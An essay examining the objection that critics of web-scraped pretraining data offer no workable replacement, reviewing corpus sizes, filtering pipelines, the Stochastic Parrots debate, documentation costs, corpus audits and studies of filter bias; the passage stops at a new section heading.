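# The objection that critics of web-scale pretraining data offer no workable replacement

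## What the objection claims and how a replacement can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It acquires this ability mainly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it works through a very large body of text (the corpus) and adjusts itself after each prediction. Developers use software to copy much of that text from the public web (scraping) and then to discard most of what they copied (filtering). Critics have documented harms from both steps. A common objection is that these critics have no replacement for scraping and filtering, or at least none that could supply as much text as a modern model needs. The objection combines several claims, which have to be tested against different evidence.

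### How much text a model reads

Developers measure text in tokens, the units a model reads, which average about three quarters of an English word. The count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the corpus of the Korean model of that name contains 12.5 trillion tokens when counted with the model's own tokenizer, and more than 15 trillion with any other tokenizer its developers tried.

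Reports from 2025 and 2026 give pretraining totals of roughly 6 to 33 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 has a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The training stages in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another Korean model, add up to about 8.2 trillion. The company Reflection pretrained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 32 trillion for the smaller and 33 trillion for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

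These totals include repetition. Beam's corpus holds 13.7 trillion unique tokens, each used 1.73 times on average in training. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 150,000 years to read even the smallest of these corpora, Olmo 3's.

### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from everything the archive had collected before 2023, some 200 billion documents. They built a testbed in which researchers compete to select the best training text from this pool, and published their own selection, DCLM-Baseline, as a starting point. DCLM-Baseline is a good example of current practice because they separately tested most of the steps used to make it.

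The first step after the crawl is text extraction, which strips menus and page code. Models trained on the text that Common Crawl extracts scored 20.7 on a set of 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on text from a better extractor scored 24.1.

The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier estimates what language a page is in. For an English corpus, this step can remove more text than any other. *FLUX* (2026) reports the effect of each filter on a sample of a 2025 crawl, where language identification removed 81 percent of 425 billion tokens before any filter for prose quality was applied.

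Next, developers filter the pages with rules. One common rule keeps a page only if words such as "the", "of" and "with" occur in it at least twice, and another drops pages that repeat themselves. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied these two rules separately to raw Common Crawl text in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, and each removed about half of it. Developers themselves complain about such rules. Reflection found that a standard set would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the mathematics, code and science text it had selected from the web, about 1.8 trillion tokens.

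Deduplication then removes copies. Reflection began with 245 billion pages, and removing exact duplicates left 97 billion. Removing near-duplicates cut the English text from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion.

The quality classifier, a small model that keeps pages resembling a chosen reference set, introduces taste into the filtering. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions and answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random web pages. They kept the top-scoring 10 percent of pages. This reference set gave better models than Wikipedia did (41.0 against 35.7 on the same 22 tasks), though higher test scores don't show that the Reddit posts are better written than Wikipedia. Reflection's trial of two widely used classifiers shows how little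 agreement there is about "quality". On a small set of hand-labelled pages, chosen to be hard cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, one classifier did scarcely better than chance.

The last step is mixing, which means deciding how much of each kind of text the model is trained on and how often. Beam's mix was 35 percent English web text, 5 percent web text in other languages, 35 percent code and 24 percent science and engineering. Some of the code and science text also came from web pages. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources improved Li and colleagues' models when the web text had been through weaker filters, but made them slightly worse when the web text was DCLM-Baseline.

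DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion tokens out of an initial 240 trillion, or under 2 percent. This selection helps. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, correctly answered 64 percent of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 3 8B reached 66 percent with 6.6 times the computation.

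It is less certain that filtering will always help. Mohri and colleagues trained models repeatedly on a sample of 670 million raw tokens and on five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw text once they had made enough passes over it. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool might give better results than training on one standard filtered version at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. Beam's pretraining took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters active for each token. Reaching the crossover would therefore take some 300,000 times as much computation, and for now a developer who just stopped filtering would get a less capable model.

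### The harms that critics name

Scraped text carries stereotypes and abuse, which models can learn and even amplify. Rogers (2021) makes this point in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, a survey of the arguments for and against choosing data deliberately. Filters meant to remove abuse also remove text by and about minorities, who were often underrepresented already. Most of the people who wrote the text never consented to its use for training. Models also memorise private data. Rogers cites an experiment in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had retained contact details that appeared on only a few web pages. Developers often do not document what their corpora contain.

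This last complaint still applies. DeepSeek describes V4's pretraining data in the model card as public information from the internet and licensed data. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the accompanying paper names no specific datasets or licence sources.

The complaints also conflict with one another. Filtering more would remove more minority voices along with the abuse, and filtering less would let more abuse through. A single replacement may therefore satisfy one critic but not another.

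### Three claims in one

The objection seems to have no canonical statement. People mostly make it in passing, or make a narrower point that supports it, as OpenAI did when it told a House of Lords committee that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted work. Rogers comes nearest to cataloguing it, listing six arguments against curation and replying to each. An anonymous reviewer of her paper had argued that current training sets are so large that they are no longer a sample. Others held that an algorithm might remove bias more easily than careful selection would, or that no perfect dataset is possible. The argument closest to the objection is that deep learning promised to spare researchers from defining everything by hand, and that careful dataset design would bring that work back and also require them to find hundreds of examples for each phenomenon.

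The full argument can be fairly reconstructed as follows. Capable models need trillions of tokens, and only the open web offers that much varied text at a price anyone will pay. No workforce could read it all, so software has to select the text and will make mistakes. Each alternative that critics have named yields too little text, costs too much, or draws on the same web pages. Doing without capable models would also be a loss to the people who benefit from translation, search and tutoring. Even a developer who accepts every criticism therefore has nothing to switch to, and can reasonably continue while fixing what can be fixed.

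Part of the objection is a historical claim that critics have proposed nothing. This can be checked by reading what they wrote, and one serious proposal is enough to refute it. The only room for dispute is over what counts as a proposal. The 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper advises collecting no more data than one can document, which is plainly a proposal, though it doesn't explain how to build a corpus of ten trillion tokens.

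The objection also makes a technical claim, that no proposed replacement works at scale. Quotations are weak evidence for or against this claim. Stronger evidence comes from assembling a corpus, training a model on it and measuring the result. The answer can change from one year to the next, and so can the scale required. Li and colleagues list The Pile, an early open corpus, at 300 billion tokens; DeepSeek's larger model was trained on 110 times as much. A method that produced 2 trillion tokens would have matched the entire pretraining of Meta's Llama 2, yet it would cover only a sixteenth of DeepSeek's run. Whoever makes the technical claim has to name a scale and give a reason for it, because otherwise no replacement can ever succeed. A failed attempt also doesn't show that a replacement is impossible.

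The remaining part of the objection is the normative claim that criticism without a replacement should not change practice. No experiment tests this claim directly. The argument for it is that decisions are choices between options, so a complaint that adds no option leaves the decision-maker where she was. But criticism can add options other than a replacement corpus. Evidence of harm can inform decisions about whether to release a model, for which uses and with what documentation, and whether a smaller model would do. Rogers goes further and says that those who train on uncontrolled samples of the web should have to argue that the biases are harmless or that the benefits outweigh them.

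The normative claim also has a practical problem. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for just under four weeks, about 4 million processor-hours. If critics deserve a hearing only when they can demonstrate a working substitute at that scale, almost nobody qualifies outside a few companies, which are the ones being criticized. That seems a poor rule for finding out whether a practice does harm. This doesn't mean every criticism should change practice, and a critic who demands that developers stop altogether has more to justify than one who asks them to publish a list of sources.

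### Five tests for a replacement

The technical claim is the one that a proposed replacement can confirm or refute, and five questions decide how well it does.

The supply test is whether the method can yield trillions of tokens. Repeated text should be counted only once, since developers repeat text anyway. Earlier work summarised by Mohri and colleagues found that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes. On that rough guide, 1.5 trillion unique tokens could fill a training run as long as Olmo 3's, and about 6 trillion could fill one as long as Beam's. Both figures are far below the 200 to 500 trillion tokens that Mohri and colleagues cite as an estimate of all the text on the internet, so a replacement need only match the small part of the web that survives filtering. The repeated text must still be varied enough to stand in for what it replaces, and a good supply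 of English does not meet the need for text in other languages, such as Danish.

One criterion is how much labour or computation the method adds. Given the reading time worked out above, no method can have people judge every document. People can choose sources, write rules, or check samples, and a proposal has to specify which they would do. More human labour also doesn't necessarily produce a more capable model. Li and colleagues found human judgements of quality to be of limited value for selecting text that makes better models. They measured the models by test scores, though, and people may be much better at recognising an insult or a private address.

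To test capability, a model trained on the replacement has to be compared with a web-trained model of equal size that has read the same number of tokens. Otherwise, gains from a better design or a longer run could be mistaken for gains from better text. *DataComp-LM* offers a template for this test. At each of five scales, it fixes the model, the training recipe and the number of tokens, changes only the text, and measures the outcome on the same 53 tasks. The smallest scale takes about 26 hours on one H100 processor and the largest about 7,300, so a university group could run at least the first trials. Rankings of ten selection methods at the smaller scales correlated strongly with those at a 7-billion-parameter scale (from 0.84 at the smallest to 0.98). This suggests that small trials are a useful guide, but *DataComp-LM* tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues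 also found that raw text overtook filtered text as models grew and made more passes over the data, so a small trial can pick the wrong winner when text is scarce.

The remedy test is whether a replacement reduces the harm that critics complain of, so that harm has to be named first. This test is the easiest to forget, because a replacement can pass all the others and leave the harm unchanged. Text whose authors have all given permission resolves the complaint about consent, but it may contain as many stereotypes as scraped text, and old books that are out of copyright may well contain more. Similarly, measuring abusive output cannot show whether a minority dialect has disappeared from the corpus.

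Finally, a method is independent if it avoids relying on the same scraped text, or on models trained on it. Corpora with different names often share an origin. About 70 percent of Motif 3's pretraining corpus is from Nemotron, a family of datasets that Nvidia publishes, and one of those datasets, Nemotron-CC, is drawn from Common Crawl. The dependence can also be indirect. Reflection trained its quality classifier on pages that a language model had labeled, and language models wrote most of the instructions and answers in Li and colleagues' reference set. Newly scraped pages also include machine-written text, and DeepSeek now filters out the mass-produced kind for fear of model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models learn from other models' output. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and the harm depends partly on the kind of dependence. A library of licensed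 books sorted by a classifier like Reflection's would contain no scraped sentences, and its writers would have no complaint about consent, but scraped text would still have influenced which books were used to train the model.

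## The 2021 dispute over collecting only what can be documented

The best-known criticism of large language models weakens the claim that critics have proposed nothing. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether such models can be too big. They counted the training text as part of a model's size and made two recommendations for assembling that text.

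### What Bender and Gebru proposed

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a larger scrape is not necessarily more varied. Young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet than others do. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that between 8.8 and 15 percent are women or girls. Some older people write about age discrimination on their own blogs, but few other sites link to these blogs, so a crawler is less likely to reach them. Collecting more pages in the same way would mostly add more text from the same groups.

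Bender and colleagues recommend "a thoughtful process of deciding what to put in" rather than scraping everything and trying to weed out the bad parts later. They want curators to seek out communities underrepresented online, and they point to oral history as a model because colonial views dominate much of the written record.

Their other recommendation concerns documentation debt, their name for having a dataset that is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They argue that without documentation, nobody can examine the text to reduce the harm it does, and the people harmed have no recourse. Their solution is to budget for documentation when planning a dataset and to collect only as much text as the curators can document thoroughly within that budget. The documentation should record why the curators chose each source, how they collected it, the intended uses, and who might suffer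 from the model's errors. They cite the way archives build their collections as an example of the amount of work involved.

These proposals refute the historical claim, but they reject the goal of scale instead of meeting it. Bender and colleagues want the field to move away from ever larger models and look for techniques that work "without being endlessly data hungry". They consider that this might have a drawback, since better language models have improved speech recognition and the automatic captions that many deaf people use. They answer that the largest models are usually too slow for live captioning, and that researchers can improve speech recognition in other ways. If large models proved essential for it, developers could look for ways to limit their misuse, such as watermarking the text the models produce.

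Bender and colleagues don't estimate how large a documented corpus could be, and they did not train a model on one. Their proposal fails the supply test by design, and its effect on capability is unknown. It offers no replacement to a developer who believes that trillions of tokens are necessary, but Bender and colleagues dispute that belief.

In *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, Klein welcomed the slower research that the paper describes, in which the people affected take part from an early stage, but she had doubts about scale. She and Catherine D'Ignazio had argued that communities should own and govern the data about them. Klein now asked whether one community, or even several together, could own and govern the amount of text that a new language model requires, and she left the question open.

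### Goldberg's reply

The most widely discussed reply was *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021), by the natural language processing researcher Yoav Goldberg. He agrees with most of the original paper and urges people to read it. His first complaint is that it wrongly focuses on model size. Small models can also learn from bad text, repeat it and be impossible to interpret, so people who hear that size is the danger may wrongly conclude that small models are safe.

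Gebru replied on social media that the size of the training data was part of what they meant. Goldberg then added that the paper shows only that size does not guarantee quality or diversity, and that this is no reason to think size is harmful. He saw no reason to expect a large amount of high-quality text to produce a worse model than a small amount would. Such text might be hard to collect, which he called "a challenge".

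This reply does not address documentation debt. If the cost of documenting a corpus grows with the amount of text, a fixed budget covers a smaller share of a larger corpus, and size is then a problem in itself. Whether the cost does grow that way depends on the documentation method, and neither side worked this out.

Goldberg also objects that Bender and colleagues, as he reads them, want models to reflect the world as they think it should be. He argues that a model of language as people actually use it is at least as legitimate, and that such a model has to include slurs and prejudice. Scholars who study political speech or old books need them, novelists use them, and a model trained without examples of abuse could not recognise it. He accepts that there may be room for both kinds of model.

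Readers replied to Goldberg below his post. One agreed that a model should reflect actual use but doubted that web text does, since it is not a natural sample of how people speak and write. This reader added that a model may also exaggerate the biases in that text. Another said that Bender and colleagues had never recommended the restrictions Goldberg was arguing against. Goldberg conceded that one could read the relevant section of their paper as a list of risks for users to weigh, in which case most of this disagreement disappears.

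Goldberg does not make the full objection in his post, though people sometimes treat the post as a defence of web-scale scraping. He does not argue that capable models need trillions of tokens or that curation could never supply them, nor does he ask critics to produce a substitute before criticising.

### Rogers on the arguments against curation

Rogers accepts Goldberg's point about actual use, with a qualification. Someone studying the outlook of Reddit users should not alter a Reddit-based corpus, but that corpus is then evidence about Reddit users, and a model trained on it cannot be considered general-purpose. Developers also may not want the natural distribution, because most everyday questions are about the time and the weather, and a question-answering system trained on those would be of little use.

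Three of the arguments Rogers collects resemble the objection. One is that an algorithm might deal with bias better than careful selection, for example by learning what abuse looks like and blocking it in the output. Rogers grants that this may be true and calls it an empirical question, but she replies that the algorithm would not save much of the work. To find out whether it blocks abuse, someone still has to define abuse, collect examples and check that they were not in the model's training data.

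Another argument is that no dataset can be perfect, because most words and constructions are so rare that no natural collection of text contains enough examples of each. Rogers replies that a dataset can still be better than the current ones. She would count it as progress if a system for judging the tone of a text could handle negation and did not associate football fans with violence.

Critics of curation also say there is no single right way to do it. Curators have to decide which values and social categories a corpus should reflect, and these differ between countries. Discrimination by skin tone, for instance, is tied to race in the United States and to ethnicity, caste and class in India. Rogers considers this a good argument against imposing one set of choices on everybody. She proposes publishing the choices so that people can see whom a model represents.

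Her main point is that nobody can avoid choosing. Using a convenience sample, a collection of whatever is easiest to obtain, is also curation. For DCLM-Baseline, for example, Li and colleagues used a classifier to select which tenth of the remaining pages to keep, partly by their resemblance to popular posts on one Reddit forum. A developer who scrapes the web therefore can't claim to be more neutral than a curator.

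This weakens the objection's assumption that careful selection is optional, but it does not show that careful selection can reach the same scale. Rogers's example of good practice is the British National Corpus, which linguists built by sampling many kinds of speech and writing, recording who the speakers were and negotiating with publishers over copyright. None of those steps is easy for a corpus of trillions of words.

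### What documentation would cost

How much data a documentation budget can cover depends on what counts as documenting. Under the strictest standard, someone must read everything. At the reading pace assumed earlier for Olmo 3's corpus, 15 trillion tokens (about 11 trillion words) would take 750 million hours, or 375,000 working years. A budget for 1,000 full-time readers would cover about 40 billion tokens in a year, which is under one percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Under this standard, the proposal would rule out every current model.

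A more reasonable standard is a reliable estimate of what the corpus contains, which requires only a random sample. Suppose that about 1 percent of the documents are advertisements, and that an auditor wants to know the rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The number of documents needed is

*n* = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001<sup>2</sup> ≈ 38,000

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95 percent confidence, 0.01 is the expected rate, 0.99 is the rate of everything else, and 0.001 is the margin of error. The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 38,000 documents are enough for a billion pages or for a trillion. The 23.6 billion web documents in a corpus that Essential AI (2025) describes in *Essential-Web v1.0* average about 1,000 tokens each, or three minutes' reading.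 One person could read the sample in about a year.

Goldberg is right, then, that size hardly matters for common content, but measuring rare content takes a much larger sample. If one document in a million contains something dangerous, a sample of 38,000 has about a 4 percent chance of including even one. Finding none is weak reassurance, because it is compatible with a rate as high as one in 12,700, which would be almost 1.9 million documents in a corpus as large as Essential AI's. Measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within a tenth of its value, the relative precision used for the advertisements, would require 384 million documents, which would take one person nearly 10,000 years to read.

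*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, and found problems of both kinds. It estimates that face-blurring software missed at least 100 million images of real people, or 0.8 percent of the collection. A sample of 38,000 images would contain about 300 of them. The paper also estimates that at least 136,000 images, about one in 94,000, show people's résumés. At that rate, two out of three samples of the same size would contain no résumés.

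Such material can do harm even when it is rare. The contact details that GPT-2 memorised were on only a few pages, and Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool. An auditor can therefore describe the proportions of a corpus accurately and still miss the most damaging documents. Finding them requires checking every document, which only software can do.

### Documenting corpora afterwards

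In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) tested how much software can find out about existing corpora. They examined ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes of text, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama, which developers have used to train or reproduce well-known language models. The largest, the English part of a Common Crawl corpus called mC4, has 2.7 trillion tokens. Their sixteen analyses rely on counting features across a whole corpus, such as document lengths, web domains or repeated phrases, and on searching an index for particular strings. When a full count would not fit in memory, as with every sequence of ten words, they replaced each sequence with a short numerical code and accepted a small loss of accuracy.

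They found a lot that the corpora's makers had not reported. About half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. The English part of mC4 contained an estimated 4 billion phone numbers and 200 million email addresses. They also looked for 82 sets of test questions in four of the corpora. Most were absent, but RedPajama contained more than half of the examples from eight of the sets, so training on it could have exposed a model to the answers before it was tested. They also found problems they had not looked for, such as masses of pages generated from a single template, which showed up as unusually common document lengths. The team behind Dolma, another open corpus, used these results while building it and found errors in how it had removed duplicates.

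The measurements vary in reliability. Elazar and colleagues used text patterns to find personal details and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In C4, 92 of the 100 phone number matches were real, compared with 66 in mC4 and 7 in a collection of image captions. Checking matches reveals the false ones but not the phone numbers that the patterns missed. Toxic language is even harder to measure. A classifier found it in 1 to 16.5 percent of documents, depending on the corpus, and a word-based method found it in 0.01 to 16.6 percent. Bender and colleagues had warned about this kind of audit, noting that one widely used toxicity classifier gave higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalised groups, and that an auditor has to know beforehand which groups to ask about.

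Later work has greatly reduced the storage needed for searching. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a data structure from bioinformatics that compresses and indexes text at the same time. The index takes up 44 percent as much space as the text, while the system Elazar and colleagues used needs about twice as much space as the text. One machine indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days, and Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. The 46 terabytes include all 17 terabytes of DCLM-Baseline, which is 22 times as large as the biggest training set that Bender and colleagues listed in 2021.

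Such an index can find a string that occurs once in trillions of words, which a sample almost never will. But the searcher has to know the string, so an auditor can't look up the phone numbers of millions of strangers, though each of them could look up their own. Hong and colleagues also point out that a public search tool for LAION-5B, an earlier image collection, could help people remove their personal information but could equally help others gather it.

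Essential AI instead labelled every document. It trained a small model to imitate a large model's labels on a set of examples, then used the small model to label all 24 trillion tokens in about 90,000 processor-hours. That is roughly 2 percent of the processor-hours that Reflection used to pretrain Beam, though on different chips. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a corpus undescribed. The labels cover subject, type of page, difficulty, quality and errors in text extraction. They don't cover who wrote a page, whether the writer agreed to its use or whether it is abusive. A developer could add a label for abuse, but it would be only as accurate as the model's judgement.

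Sampling has improved too. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured pornography, gambling advertisements and similar spam in Chinese text without a fixed list of words to look for. They trained a tokenizer on a small part of each corpus, sampled in a single pass through the text. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by joining characters that often occur together, so the vocabulary includes the stock phrases of spam sites. A language model then used web searches to help sort the phrases into categories. With 0.25 percent of the text, the method ran 148 times faster than on the full corpus and estimated the share of each category with an error of about 4 percent. As one would expect of a sample, it missed some of the full vocabulary, recovering only 77 percent.

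In the eleven Chinese corpora that Zhang and colleagues audited, spam and similar material made up between 0.5 and 83 percent. In Common Crawl's Chinese text, it rose from 38 percent in 2025 to almost 80 percent in 2026. These figures count only vocabulary items of three or more Chinese characters, so they do not give the share of pages. The rise in Common Crawl still shows that documentation goes out of date, and that a developer who returns to the same source has to document it again. Zhang and colleagues add that toxicity, political bias and personal information need other methods, because these usually depend on whole sentences or records.

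*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that, on average, 5.4 percent of documents in open pretraining corpora are politically engaged, and that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about three to one. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Bender and colleagues, who argued that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in web text than in the population. A count of left- and right-leaning documents does not measure that difference.

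Audits like these can greatly reduce the documentation debt, at a small cost compared with training. They cannot recover facts that nobody recorded when the text was collected, such as why a curator chose a source or what its authors had agreed to. They also require access to the corpus, and Elazar and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google disclosed little about the training data of GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Only the developers can document a corpus like that, and they could run most of these audits with existing public tools.

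## What filters remove from scraped text, and how far they can be repaired

An audit of a finished corpus doesn't cover the text its developers discarded. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined the text discarded from one corpus, C4. They found that a crude filter against offensive language had removed a large share of the pages in minority dialects. Later studies tested other filters and found smaller or different effects. Much of this criticism is a call for better filters, which developers can adopt without giving up web data.

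### C4 and its list of banned words

Researchers at Google made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language classifier rated less than 99 percent likely to be English. They also deleted every page that contained even one word from a public list of "bad" words, whatever the page was about.

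*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) describes a 403-word version of the list, apparently from the picture agency Shutterstock, which used it to filter its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock chose words for things it would not want to suggest that people look at. That is a sensible criterion for search suggestions, where leaving out the word "sex" does little harm. Filtering a corpus with the same list can remove sex education along with the pornography.

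Dodge and colleagues compared C4, which has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, with a version made without the list, which has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens. The list therefore removed under 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text. The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages that stayed, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

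They then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. In a hand-checked sample of 50, 22 percent of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was the kind of text the list targeted, but the rest included discussions of same-sex marriage.

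Dodge and colleagues measured the effect on dialects with software that estimates from word choice which variety of English a text is in. By its estimates, the list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. The software learned these categories from tweets, so its labels for web pages are uncertain.

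But the list explains only part of the shortage of these dialects. African American English makes up 0.07 percent of the pages in C4. If the list had removed no pages in that dialect, the share would still have been only about 0.11 percent. The rest of the shortage comes from the crawl and C4's other filters, or from the software's failure to recognise the dialect.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering scraped text with word lists, but the practice has survived. *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a Dutch language model, reports deleting every document that contained a listed word, even an ambiguous one such as "zak", which can simply mean "bag". According to its appendix, the list is strict, and later versions will also use measures such as automatic classification.

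### Quality and language filters

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the filters that remove pages for poor quality or for not being in English. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page about the owner, and used software to extract the owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. The filters came from models and corpora from 2023 or earlier, such as GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA.

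A quality classifier like GPT-3's selects partly by topic. When Lucy and colleagues used a classifier modelled on it to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, 33 percent of the pages from home inspectors' sites were removed, and 23 percent of those from real estate agents' sites. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth, 38 percent of news correspondents' pages and 37 percent of game developers' pages remained. If scores were unrelated to occupation, all four figures would be about 10 percent. The classifier's reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, which have more in common with journalism than with house inspections.

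Other results were less expected. Lucy and colleagues had thought the filters would favour organisations, which can pay editors, but the filters generally kept more of the pages written by individuals. The quality filters gave slightly lower scores to pages from less prestigious occupations. A country's wealth made no significant difference.

Location had a greater effect on the results of the language filters. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed a first check for English. Subject matter accounts for part of this gap, since many of the Asian sites list equipment and other products. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four language filters after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and length. Some of these pages contained names of products,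 people or places that the software misclassified as another language, and others gave the same text in two languages.

The real losses may be larger, because Lucy and colleagues left out pages that failed the first check and tested each filter alone, while developers apply several in turn. They did not test newer classifiers such as the one used for DCLM-Baseline, which works in a similar way and probably also keeps pages on some topics more often than others. They add that some site owners would rather not have their writing used at all and would not consider its removal a harm.

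### Seven filters on the same pages

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It begins by reviewing 55 technical reports on English language models and finds eight ways of keeping harmful text out of a corpus. Some developers take text only from established sources such as Wikipedia and books, or start from pages that Reddit users have upvoted. Others discard pages that differ too much from a reference set, text that a toxicity classifier flags, text that contains listed words, or whole sites on a blocklist. A few involve people in choosing or checking the text. Others rely on a company safety policy, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. The reports on ten systems, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no such measures.

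Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They used software to find people's names and matched them to Wikidata, an open database that records gender and place of birth. This gave an average of 128,025 mentions per sample, which they divided into men and women of Western origin and men and women of post-colonial origin. The post-colonial groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

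The table shows Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures for the percentage of mentions each filter removed. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives women's share of the remaining mentions.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 21.2% |
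| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 21.4% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 21.5% |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 21.4% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 22.1% |
| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 24.7% |

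Before filtering with the Shutterstock list, which C4 made notorious, each sample contains about 27,477 mentions of women and 100,548 of men. The list removes about 1,090 mentions of women, or 4 percent (4.2 percent for Western women and 3 percent for post-colonial women), and about 2,206 mentions of men, or 2.2 percent. Women therefore lose mentions at nearly twice the rate of men, but their share of all mentions falls only from 21.5 to 21.2 percent. The larger imbalance was there before filtering, and some of it may come from the method, since Wikidata has more entries for men.

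C4's version of the rule might have a stronger effect, because its developers deleted the whole page when it contained a listed word, while Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence. Their study also counts who is mentioned, which is weak evidence of who wrote the text or in what dialect.

In Stranisci and Hardmeier's data, all five filters, a mix of word lists and toxicity classifiers, removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men overall. Some of the differences are tiny. With Perspective, the gap between Western women and Western men is four or five mentions per sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that the filters always remove mentions of women at a higher rate, but their table contains exceptions when women and men are divided into Western and post-colonial groups. HateBase removed 0.6 percent of the mentions of post-colonial men and 0.5 percent of those of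 Western women, and Perspective removed 0.11 percent of the mentions of post-colonial women and of each group of men.

The two quality filters had far larger effects, in the opposite direction. The one modelled on pages linked from Reddit removed 45 percent of the mentions of Western men and 33 percent of those of Western women, which raised women's share to 24.7 percent. Stranisci and Hardmeier give this result little weight because quality filters do not target harmful text. That is reasonable in a study of harm reduction, but a developer who used this filter with the Shutterstock list would probably end up with a larger share of mentions of women than the crawl had.

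Quality filters also remove little abusive text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 percent of all sentences and, according to the paper's table, 90.5 percent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The second figure is 93.5 percent in the paper's text, and Stranisci and Hardmeier's 2025 preprint has the same mismatch. With either figure, the filter kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall.

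The filters that do target harm flag different text. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences FastText flagged. The Shutterstock list mostly matched words about sex, while the most frequent matches for HateBase, a list of hate speech terms, included "slave" but also "married to".

Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest that filters could in future guide human curators, and they plan to evaluate filters with anti-discrimination associations. They concede that filters that remove harmful content while preserving the representation of vulnerable groups are still lacking. This concession is the best evidence for the objection so far, because it comes from critics who tested the filters developers use and found none satisfactory. Keeping a large multilingual corpus current and manually curated is also very expensive and slow, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual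 Crawled Corpus* (2022), a paper on the OSCAR corpus.

### Repairing a filter without replacing the corpus

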